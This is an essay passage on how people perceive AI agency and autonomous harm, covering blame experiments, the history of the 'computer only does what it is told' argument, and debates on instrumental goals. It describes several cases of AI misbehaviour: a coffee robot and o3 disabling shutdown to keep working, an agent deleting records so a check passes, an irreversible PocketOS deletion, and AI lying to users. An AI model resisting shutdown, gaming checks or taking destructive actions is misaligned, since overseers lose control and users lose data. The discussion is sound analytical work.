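Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people a specific story rather than asking them to rate machines in the abstract. In the story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does it by hacking into bank accounts. As in the last version of the veterinary clinics' story, the person sets a harmless goal and the machine picks a harmful way to reach it.

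Fifty participants rated the user and the AI separately on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated the AI higher as a cause of the loss (80 against 42), in blame (78 against 45) and in how far it could have foreseen the outcome (68 against 38). They put the likelihood of the loss at 16 without the AI and 38 without the user, so they thought the loss depended more on the AI. When they explained their answers, 26% mentioned intent or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken rule.

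In their next experiment, with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, the user ordered the hacking, which makes it a case of misuse. Another version repeated the original story. In the last, nobody asked the AI for money. It worked out that wealth would increase its influence over society and hacked the banks to get it.

| Who decided what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
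|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The ratings reverse when the AI chooses the method, and an AI that sets out to gain power scores about the same as one that was only trying to please its user. Carro and Lagnado conclude that participants looked for whoever had acted knowingly and without being directed by someone else. This is close to the distinction between an agent and a tool, and people with no training in the subject made it after reading a few lines of text.

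Participants did not treat the AI quite like a person, though. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the banks. Participants rated the human at about 92 as a cause, about 13 points higher than they had rated the AI for the same act. When one of the two ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had.

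These results partly support Margaryan's worry that talk of machine agency lets the people behind the machine escape responsibility. When the story included a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants rated the developer about as high as the AI as a cause of the loss. The user's ratings fell, while the AI's hardly changed. So seeing the AI as an agent did not stop people from holding the developer responsible. The user's blame dropped from 50 to 28 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that made the transfers. Participants blamed the tool more than the model that had directed it.

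The British and American participants answered online. The story told them what the AI had done, so they did not have to think of it themselves or find it likely. Describing the AI as choosing for itself may also have raised its ratings. Still, the experiments show that people have no trouble following a story of autonomous harm and judging the machine in it. This fits the polls, in which more people accept the idea when a pollster describes it than bring it up themselves.

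### Why an AI agent doesn't frighten people more

This makes the public's hesitation more puzzling. According to a well-known evolutionary argument, humans detect agents too readily because missing a real one is more dangerous than imagining one. An animal that mistakes wind in the grass for a leopard loses a few seconds, while one that ignores a real leopard may die. Not all biologists accept this, since an animal that bolts at the noise does better than one that first considers who made it. But if the argument is even roughly right, people should see too many dangerous agents rather than too few.

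The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that agents are also what people fear most. His essay *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), which also ran in the Los Angeles Times, explained why Americans worried so little about climate change. Gilbert wrote that brains evolved to think about other people and their intentions. He said this was why people worried more about anthrax, which somebody had spread on purpose but which caused almost no deaths a year, than about influenza, which caused at least a quarter of a million. "Global warming isn't trying to kill us, and that's a shame," he wrote. An AI agent that pursues a goal at people's expense would seem to have the intent that Gilbert found missing from climate change.

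But Gilbert listed three other features of threats that alarm people: they offend moral feelings, they are immediate, and they arrive suddenly. A future AI takeover is not immediate, and software that improves a little every month is the kind of gradual change he thought people barely notice. AI also breaks no ancient taboo, though anger at AI companies may be starting to have the same effect. So by his account, an AI agent could leave people fairly calm. His essay was an argument rather than an experiment, and he said the answers came quickly once an editor had asked the question.

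A better-supported explanation is that how people respond to machines differs from how they think about them. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism*, a study of health-care chatbots, distinguishes mindless anthropomorphism, in which people follow a social script and find a chatbot friendly, from mindful anthropomorphism, in which they consider whether it is humanlike. The study cites work by Kim and Sundar in which people refused to see a website as humanlike. Banks and Li review further evidence that people can behave as if a machine has a mind but deny that it does when asked.

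The automatic response and the considered one can even appear in the same conversation. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) examined how people with emotional ties to an AI talk about it. About 40% of the accounts described the AI as having an independent consciousness, and in many of these, people also acknowledged that it was a program driven by data. Polls and rating scales record the considered answer, so they would miss an automatic one. However, Heyselaar's failed replication suggests that the automatic response may not always occur. Nearly all of this evidence is also about warmth and politeness, and none of these studies tested whether people feel immediate fear of an AI agent and then reason it away.

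Ratings by Ladak's participants are evidence against the idea that AI seems harmless because it has no body, at least as far as agency is concerned. The two AIs they rated highest for agency, Cicero and the chess and Go program AlphaZero, exist only as software, and the one they rated lowest was a robot puppy with fur and a face. A body may still affect how people picture harm. Participants rated the self-driving car, which weighs about two tonnes and shares the road with people, most responsible for hurting someone.

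A helpful manner could also make people less wary of AI, since most of them know it as something that answers politely and apologises when corrected. Ladak's participants rated the three chatbots as having less agency than the two game-playing programs, which is some indirect support for this. But the description of ChatGPT mentioned answering questions, while that of Cicero mentioned "deceptive strategies", so participants may have been rating what they had just read. A proper test would need to give people a polite or a rude version of the same system, with the same abilities, and ask them what it might do.

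Heider and Simmel's triangle seemed like a villain because it acted with hostility. It hit and chased, and viewers called it a bully even when they thought the other two shapes had provoked it. An AI agent that deletes records shows no visible hostility, only a command followed by the loss of the records. The evidence on whether this matters is mixed. Participants heavily blamed the AI in Carro and Lagnado's original story even though it had no ill will, so people can condemn a machine without seeing aggression in it. But those participants had been told what the AI did. Without being told, people may well fail to notice an agent at all, because nothing looks like an attack.

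People may also see a machine that can feel as more dangerous. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median respondent saw a 5% chance that any AI system at the time could perceive or feel anything. Yet 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Most also thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a judge or a therapist, which suggests that they don't separate what a machine can do from what it can feel as neatly as the two dimensions imply.

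Someone who links the two this closely may conclude that a machine with no feelings has no aims, and so can't turn against anyone. The answers to Dreksler's question don't prove that people think this way, because a respondent could believe that both kinds of AI are dangerous but one is more so. But if people do think this way, it would explain how they can believe ChatGPT has no more inner life than a rock, blame an AI for robbing a bank, and still find it odd that a computer might want something.

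## The argument that a computer only does what it is told

There is an argument behind the feeling that a computer can't want anything. A computer follows instructions that people write, so whatever it does, somebody told it to do. If that is right, AI can't cause harm on its own, only through a person's mistake or bad intentions. The argument is older than the electronic computer. Arthur Samuel, an engineer whose checkers program had learned to beat him, was one of its firmest defenders.

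### Lovelace and Turing

The argument usually starts with a remark by the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, and added a long commentary, *Notes by the Translator*. In Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she cautioned readers against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

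Lovelace was writing about originality. The engine could work through a formula that somebody gave it, but she did not expect it to discover a new one. She was not discussing whether such a machine could be dangerous, and she did not write that it could do *only* what we order. Later writers added "only", and people gradually came to treat her remark about the limits of what computers can achieve as a guarantee of how they will behave.

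The mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He took up the claim that a machine can never surprise us and replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the claim rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A child who has learned the rules of chess, for example, still can't tell who will win a game.

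In his other reply, Turing suggested building a simple program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil, so Turing found it strange to claim that such a machine could do only what we know how to order it to do. In 1950 this was only a proposal, so a sceptic could reserve judgement.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

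Ten years later, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a warning in the journal *Science*. His main example was IBM's checkers machines. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at the company, had written a checkers program that improved with practice. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with what Wiener called the attitude of the man in the street. People believed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and concluded that it must always remain under human control and that they could safely laugh at anyone who worried about it. Wiener wanted to reject this attitude entirely.

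Wiener explained how a learning checkers program differs from a fixed one. A fixed program scores each possible move by adding up factors, such as the pieces it would win and how freely the player's pieces could then move, using weights set by the programmer. A learning program also uses its record between games to calculate which weights would have gone best with winning, and it plays later games with those. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of this the program clearly played better than the person who had written it. The programmer had still chosen the list of factors, but Wiener thought the machine had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

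Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however well he understands cars. If a machine acts so fast that nobody can correct it before it has finished, the outcome depends on having given it the right goal at the start. We had better be sure, he wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

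Norbert Wiener's examples of what could go wrong are mundane, which makes them more convincing. If someone programs a bottle factory to maximize productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A military machine that learns from war games may find a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country. In both examples, the harm comes from a machine successfully pursuing the goal it was given, not from a machine rebelling.

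But Wiener also used more colourful language, comparing intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of dull Roman masters. He argued that nothing can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. In a 1949 text quoted by Vice, he called every degree of independence we give a machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and wrote of a genie that would not go willingly back into its bottle. The press liked this side of him. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

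Samuel's reply appeared in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that someone has not put in. If it seems to have intentions, they are the programmer's, or else "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines.

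Samuel and Wiener hardly disagreed about the checkers program. Both knew that Samuel had written its rules and that it could outplay people who knew those rules. Samuel counted everything that follows from the rules as something the programmer put in, while Wiener cared about what the programmer could foresee and stop. Samuel's answer works well against the genie and the rebellious slave, but it doesn't help the owner of the bottle factory, whose machine has no will either.

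Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" also concedes more than he seems to have noticed. The veterinary clinics' AI system had a subsidiary intention in exactly his sense when it set out to delete records so that the database would pass its check, and that intention caused the damage.

Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was at IBM, Samuel (1962) described AI as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the danger lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will.

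Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981 and had not taken over anything, but this was weak evidence against Wiener's warning, which was mainly about machines that learn. Few such machines existed. Samuel (1983), in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, complained that learning was still not noticeable in AI systems and that textbooks were still describing his work from twenty years before. In the same talk he called computers "obedient servants" that would learn if we told them to and told them how.

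### What the computer makers told the public

People in computing often repeat a story that IBM found that talk of thinking machines frightened its customers, so it gave up AI research and taught its salesmen to explain that a computer only does what it is told. If the story is true, Samuel's view was also part of IBM's official position. Only some of the story is well documented.

The image the makers wanted to correct came largely from newspapers. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, analysed the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about ENIAC, the large electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in February 1946. Journalists called it a magic brain, a robot and a mechanical Einstein, and the Los Alamos Times described it as a "mathematical Frankenstein". Photographs showed small human figures walking inside the machine as if to serve it.

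Corrections followed at once, without any involvement from IBM. The War Department, which had paid for ENIAC, cautioned that it did not replace creative human thinking. John Mauchly, one of its inventors, told a school pupil who had written to him that a calculating machine could only do arithmetic, and that a person had to decide which arithmetic it should do. When the London Times called the machine "An Electronic Brain", the physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to the editor to object. They were right about ENIAC, which was a calculator and could not think in any interesting sense.

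Martin believes the headlines influenced public opinion for decades, and surveys found that many people still saw computers as "awesome thinking machines". But headlines alone can't show what readers believed. The Computer History Museum's *1950s*, a page about computer brochures, suggests instead that most people at the time saw the computer as a calculator.

Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, writes that from the early 1950s IBM worked to reassure the public that computers were not about to take over the world's affairs. In 1957 the company helped sponsor *Desk Set*, a romantic comedy in which Spencer Tracy installs a computer in Katharine Hepburn's reference library, and supplied equipment, operators and training. The computer, Emmy, goes haywire when a technician types "Curfew" for "Corfu", and a hairpin fixes it. Ensmenger sums up the message about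 computers as "useful but dimwitted servants, and unlikely masters".

Even in this film the computer does something that nobody wanted. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the computer fires the entire research staff, the head of the network and the engineer who installed it, who isn't on the payroll. But audiences could laugh because this was an obvious mistake that a person could undo. It is an accident, like the clinics' reversed sign, and no one in the story has to wonder what Emmy wants.

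Most of the reassurance was about jobs. According to Penn State, the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that he isn't there to think, since the company has an electronic brain for that. Yood reports that the industry responded with a public relations campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the idea that the electronic brain would destroy jobs. The Computer History Museum notes that after computers helped count the votes in the 1960 election, IBM asked in an advertisement who had won the "computer battle" and answered, "You did." Sales were also a motive. Thomas Haigh's *Chromium Plated Tabulator* describes how manufacturers set out from 1953 to "educate" managers about the value of their machines.

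Describing a computer as an obedient servant can reassure people about two different fears, that it will take their jobs and that it will pursue goals of its own. On this view, a machine that can do nothing without instructions needs a person to give them, so it doesn't threaten clerks' jobs or humanity.

The evidence is weaker on AI research, though IBM's interest in it did cool. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, though work on checkers and chess continued. The council gives no reason for that position. Samuel recalled in 1983 that IBM didn't like its engineers wasting company time on checkers. He said he got much of his computer time between 11 at night and 7 in the morning, by offering his program as a way to test new machines. He didn't mention frightened customers.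 Fear of bad publicity may have contributed, but so may ordinary thrift, and none of these histories quotes an instruction to salesmen. Samuel also still held to the argument in his eighties, when he had no product to sell, so there is little reason to doubt that he believed it.

People soon took it for granted that a computer only does what it is told. In October 1961 Science News ran *Electronic Computers Are Not "Think" Machines*. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told readers of Fortune that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program that people feed into it. Creative Computing (1977) included the idea that a computer is an "obedient intellectual slave" in a list of myths about computers. The magazine considered this myth more persistent than the one that computers only do arithmetic, and more damaging because it constrains people's thinking.

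### Taking the argument apart

The investor Marc Andreessen revived the argument in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that AI is mathematics and code, which people build, own, use and control. He called the idea that it might develop a mind of its own and decide to kill us "a superstitious handwave", and said AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, took a similar view in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He said it was "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up.

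Both men are attacking a story about a machine that wakes up. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as worried as anyone can be, reject the same story. Whether a computer can do harm in pursuit of a goal is a separate question, and to answer it with "it's just code" one needs something like the following argument:

1. Unless it breaks down, a computer does only what its program tells it to do.
2. People write the program.
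3. When people tell a machine to do something, they intend the result, or can at least foresee it and stop it.
4. So whatever a working computer does, somebody intended it, or could have foreseen and stopped it.

The opening premise is true, since every step a computer takes follows from its program and its inputs. But this is equally true of a payroll system, a chess program and a virus that wipes hard drives, so knowing that something is code doesn't tell us which of these it is. Andreessen's toaster doesn't help, because people don't worry about a toaster for the same reason they don't ask it to manage a database, which is that it can do very little. To find out what a program will do, we have to run it, test it or study it closely. Even a programmer who knows every line may not know what the program will do, which is Turing's point about surprise.

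The claim that people write the program described most software in Samuel's time well. Burck's article mentions that this made it difficult to get a machine to classify things, because a researcher had to spell out the method and people often can't say how they do it. Most of us can recognise a friend's face across a street but couldn't write down the rules for doing so.

Engineers now avoid this problem by training neural networks. A network is a list of numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The numbers start out more or less random. In training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from a good one, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. People write the training code and choose the examples and the measure of success,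 but they don't write the numbers, and they can't simply read the numbers to learn what the network will do in a new situation.

Samuel chose the factors in his checkers program, such as the value of the pieces, and the machine adjusted their weights. In a modern network, training determines both the factors and their weights. That is how the agent in the coin game could learn the wrong goal, even though nobody wrote code to make it ignore the coin.

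Training is in a sense a roundabout way of giving instructions, but calling it that changes the meaning of "told". If a father raises his son to be honest and the boy becomes a thief, we wouldn't usually say the father told him to steal. Even Adler (2008), a philosopher keen to set limits on machines, saw that the slogan covers only some of them. In *The Challenge to the Computer*, he agreed that a programmed computer does only what its program lays down, and he left such computers out of the discussion for that reason. He was interested in machines that people build to learn, solve problems and decide.

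The remaining premise, that people intend or can at least foresee and stop what they tell a machine to do, fails most plainly, even for hand-written software. Every programmer has written code that ran exactly as written but didn't do what they wanted. The clinics' reversed "less than" sign is an example. Usually the damage is small, because a person notices and fixes the line. Wiener argued that people have less chance to catch such mistakes as machines become faster and harder to follow. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody had time to intervene.

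A computer is certain to do what it is told only in the sense that its circuits carry out the instructions in its program. It can do that and still do something that no one intended, foresaw or could stop. The slogan is reassuring because it is easy to confuse carrying out instructions with giving people what they asked for.

### One machine, two true descriptions

Some people will accept all this and still feel that a machine can't really have a goal, because it is only circuits underneath. The philosopher Daniel Dennett examined this intuition for much of his career. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and earlier papers, he described three ways of predicting what something will do.

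We can predict what a car's navigation system will do by taking any of three stances that Dennett described. In the physical stance, we would follow the electric currents through its chips and apply the laws of physics, which would work in principle but take far too long. In the design stance, we assume that the system does what its designers built it to do: it stores a map, looks up the traffic and computes the quickest route. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. We would say that it is trying to get us to the station by nine and believes the bridge is closed, so it will send us round by the ring road.

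All three descriptions are true of the same computer at once, just as "the ink forms the letter A" and "she has written her name" can both be true of the same mark. The description in terms of goals leaves out nearly everything about the chips and still gives the right prediction, and for a complicated system it may be the only one of the three that anyone has time to use. Fortnow complains that calling a computation an agent is only a metaphor. That is sometimes true, but if talk of goals reliably predicts what a program will do when circumstances change, it describes a real pattern in the program's behaviour.

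A common objection is that this makes it too easy to attribute goals to things. A thermostat could be said to want the room to be at 20 degrees, or even a stone to want to reach the ground. Dennett was willing to include the thermostat. A more cautious answer is that talk of goals is justified only when it helps us explain or predict something that a simple mechanical description doesn't. It adds nothing for the stone and very little for the thermostat, since one sentence about a switch explains everything the thermostat does. It adds more for an AI agent that meets a lock and finds a password, because someone who knows the agent's goal will expect it to look for another way in, which would surprise someone who thinks only of fixed commands.

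Other philosophers, including John Searle, held that a computer only behaves *as if* it had beliefs and aims. This may be right, and it matters a great deal to whether we owe the computer anything. It doesn't matter much to the clinics, whose records are lost whether the system wanted to pass the check or only behaved as if it did.

Samuel thought his opponents had to believe in magic or accept that the human will is an illusion. Dennett's view offers a third option, that human beings are entirely mechanisms and still have goals and make choices. If that is possible for a brain, then being a mechanism can't by itself rule out goals in a computer.

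### Would an intelligent machine want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a much better objection, which is that an intelligent machine would not want to rule anybody. He does not deny that machines can have goals. In an essay about Wiener, he even praises him for showing that feedback and control can account for purposes and goals, which had been a mystery.

Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't determine what the goal is. Humans often want to dominate others, but that desire comes from evolution, because they descend from animals that competed for mates and food. An AI system has no such ancestors. He thinks people who expect a superintelligent computer to seize power are confusing intelligence with the temperament of an ambitious man. Andreessen makes the same point about evolution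 in the best part of his essay.

Pinker returned to the subject this autumn, after the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. He declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and instead wrote at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In the forecast's worst ending, an AI system covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker openly disbelieves such forecasts.

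The people he disagrees with mostly share his starting point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. If so, we have no reason to expect a clever machine to be either cruel or kind. The two sides disagree about what a system would do to achieve a goal unrelated to power.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Nobody has given it a survival instinct, but as he writes in *Human Compatible* (2019), "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

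Suppose the robot scores one point if it delivers the coffee and nothing if it doesn't, and there is a one in twenty chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the switch first, its expected score is 1. A robot that always picks the higher score will disable the switch, though it feels nothing about being switched off. If we took away 0.1 points for touching the switch, that option would score 0.9 and the robot would leave the switch alone. But we would have to think of the switch beforehand, along with other ways the robot could avoid being switched off, such as locking the kitchen door, hiding, or telling the owner that everything is fine.

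Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have made the same argument about resources. Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has some reason to acquire them. Philosophers call acquiring them an instrumental goal, because it is a means to something else. In the scene from *AI 2027* that Pinker quotes, the machine wants room for solar panels and doesn't seem to want to dominate anybody.

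However, a machine can have a reason to do something and still not do it. A robot sent only to fetch coffee gains almost nothing from taking over the café, and might easily fail and get no coffee. The argument is strongest for a system with an open-ended goal, plenty of ability and little to lose. Russell himself thinks the problem is avoidable, and proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want. If such a robot sees its owner reach for the off switch, it learns that carrying on would probably be a mistake, so it has a reason to let itself be switched off.

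Pinker also finds it absurd that a machine could be clever enough to outwit humanity yet too stupid to understand what a person meant by a request. He argues that intelligence includes weighing one aim against another and grasping what a speaker intends, and that engineers test things before they hand over control. Present systems give him some support, since a language model can usually tell what a person means by a careless request instead of taking it literally. But a system can understand what someone wants and still not act on it. After the deletion at PocketOS, the agent responsible stated clearly that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

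Experiments have begun to test this directly. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and let them discover that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In some runs, some models, including OpenAI's o3, altered the shutdown program so that they could carry on, and a few did so even when told to allow the shutdown. This looks much like Russell's robot. However, when researchers at Google DeepMind tried a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resistance disappeared once they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The model may simply have been trying to follow two conflicting instructions.

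Those who share Russell's worry still have to show that trained systems pursue goals steadily over weeks, not just minutes, as this reasoning requires. Much of the argument was developed for an ideal agent with one fixed goal, and a language model that drops a task when the user changes the subject is not obviously like that. Those who share the worry also have to show how a system would go from protecting a task to taking power, since altering a script is a very small step in that direction.

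If a machine has no evolved lust for power, it has one less reason to work against people, but it can still have the coffee robot's reason, which is that it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. To answer that concern, Pinker and those who agree with him need evidence that systems which understand what people want will also let people interrupt them, and will keep doing so when they are more capable, less closely watched and a few minutes from finishing the job.

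## Judging AI by earlier technologies and by fiction

When people meet something new, they compare it with something they know and expect it to behave the same way. Early motorists, for example, called the car a horseless carriage. People judge AI this way too, and few work through arguments about whether a robot sent to fetch coffee would resist being switched off. Someone who groups AI with electricity will expect some years of upheaval and then cheaper goods. Someone who groups it with nuclear power will expect accidents and cover-ups. Someone who thinks of *The Terminator* may expect an army of metal skeletons, or may laugh at the idea.

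### What people have feared in technology

Nuclear power is evidence against the idea that people see only the good side of a new technology. Many Americans dreaded it even though its backers promised cheap, almost unlimited electricity and American nuclear plants had killed hardly anyone by the late 1970s.

To find out why, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists in Oregon developed the psychometric method. People rate many hazards on many qualities, and the researchers look for a few dimensions that explain most of the ratings. Their first large study, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), covered 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, X-rays, bicycles and lawn mowers.

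In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic compared how different groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, both put nuclear power first. Experts on risk put it 20th, below swimming and bicycles. The lay people expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but they thought a bad year could be a catastrophe.

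Slovic's article also includes a map of 81 hazards, based on ratings of 18 qualities. Factor analysis reduced most of these qualities to two dimensions. "Dread" risk is high when people have a gut fear of a hazard, feel that they can't control it, think it could kill many at once, and see the danger and the benefits going to different people. "Unknown" risk is high when the harm is new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both dimensions, lawn mowers scored low on both, and genetic engineering was an extreme case of an unknown risk. The higher a hazard's dread score, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

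None of the 18 qualities covered whether a hazard pursues a goal. The closest was control, which concerns whether people can prevent or limit the harm, so an avalanche and an AI system that disables its off switch could get the same score. People cause much of the harm from handguns on purpose, and no scale recorded that either. Leaving out the hazard's own goals was reasonable at the time, since none of these technologies chose its own actions.

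The psychometric studies therefore can't show whether people find it strange for a technology to be an active threat, because participants weren't asked about that. They do suggest that people could dread AI without seeing it as an agent. AI is new, even its makers don't fully understand it, most people had no say in its arrival, and the warnings about it involve mass death. Those qualities would put it near nuclear reactors on Slovic's map, even for someone who thinks it has no more goals of its own than a reactor does. So the high levels of concern in the September polls are weak evidence that people believe AI could cause harm on its own, except where the pollsters asked about that directly.

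### The argument from precedent

The history of frightening technologies can also reassure people. Those who appeal to it usually argue that AI will be a tool because every technology so far, from the plough to the internet, has been one. They usually add that the present warnings are probably exaggerated, because people have often panicked about technologies that turned out fine.

People who doubt warnings about AI can cite genetic engineering. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on strict precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. No such disaster followed, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years.

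But it is hard to find evidence that most alarms are false. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, and judged that only four were clearly false. Many of the others concerned real risks or questions that scientists had not settled. This suggests that people are too quick to call an alarm false, though the 88 cases were not a random sample of warnings and so don't show how often warnings are wrong. Manufacturers of asbestos and leaded petrol reassured the public for decades, while the people who warned about these products were right. A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years repairing the date bug in old computers, and when little went wrong on January 1, 2000, many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

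Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best modern defense of the claim that AI will be a tool like earlier ones in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep control of, that it will change society over decades, and that it is not an agent in determining its own future. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They add in a note that an individual user may still find it helpful to think of a particular system as an intern or a co-worker.

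Narayanan and Kapoor reason from how slowly people put inventions to use. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factories gained from it only after their owners rearranged them around production lines and trained workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay with AI wherever mistakes do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn from crashes. They are also less impressed than most people by the popularity of chatbots. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

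Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A program that plans brilliantly may still have little power if nobody connects it to anything important. People who fear superintelligence generally doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on keeping power from it. They think there is time to do so because benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it.

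This argument is much stronger than a list of past technologies that turned out fine, because it gives a reason why AI should follow the same course. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputed that reason in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). A hospital that buys a program to predict sepsis has to hold meetings, hire engineers and train its staff, but a doctor who wants advice from ChatGPT just types in a question. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It argues that AI is so general, and so like a human assistant, that nobody has to rebuild anything to use it, so it spreads at the pace of the boldest users. The group expects AI companies, the boldest users of all, to use AI to make better AI.

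In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that surveys of doctors' use of AI include tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

That dispute is about speed, which may not be what matters. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the impacts may arrive gradually at first but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. AI could spread as slowly as earlier technologies and still differ from them if, like ivy on a wall, it kept going after people stopped working on it.

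Critics have proposed several differences between AI and earlier technologies that could make precedent a poor guide. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that when machines replaced muscle power, people went on to work with their brains, and asks what they would do if machines replaced that too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the New York Times in an interview quoted by Prospect about AI systems that seemed to lie to their users against their instructions, a concern that earlier machines did not raise.

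For autonomous harm, the important difference between technologies is whether they select actions in pursuit of a goal. Suppose someone lists 100 past technologies and finds none that did. Under a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one to the number of hits and two to the number of trials, the chance that the next technology will is 1 in 102. Even that would be a good reason to test it carefully. But the rule assumes that the next technology comes from the same group as the others, and AI companies are deliberately building systems that plan and act, so the list is very weak evidence about AI.

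Precedent is better evidence about the people around a machine than about the machine itself. It can indicate how long offices take to change their habits, how regulators respond to accidents, and how often companies skip precautions when they are in a hurry. Oddly, Narayanan and Kapoor turned out to be too optimistic partly about these human responses.

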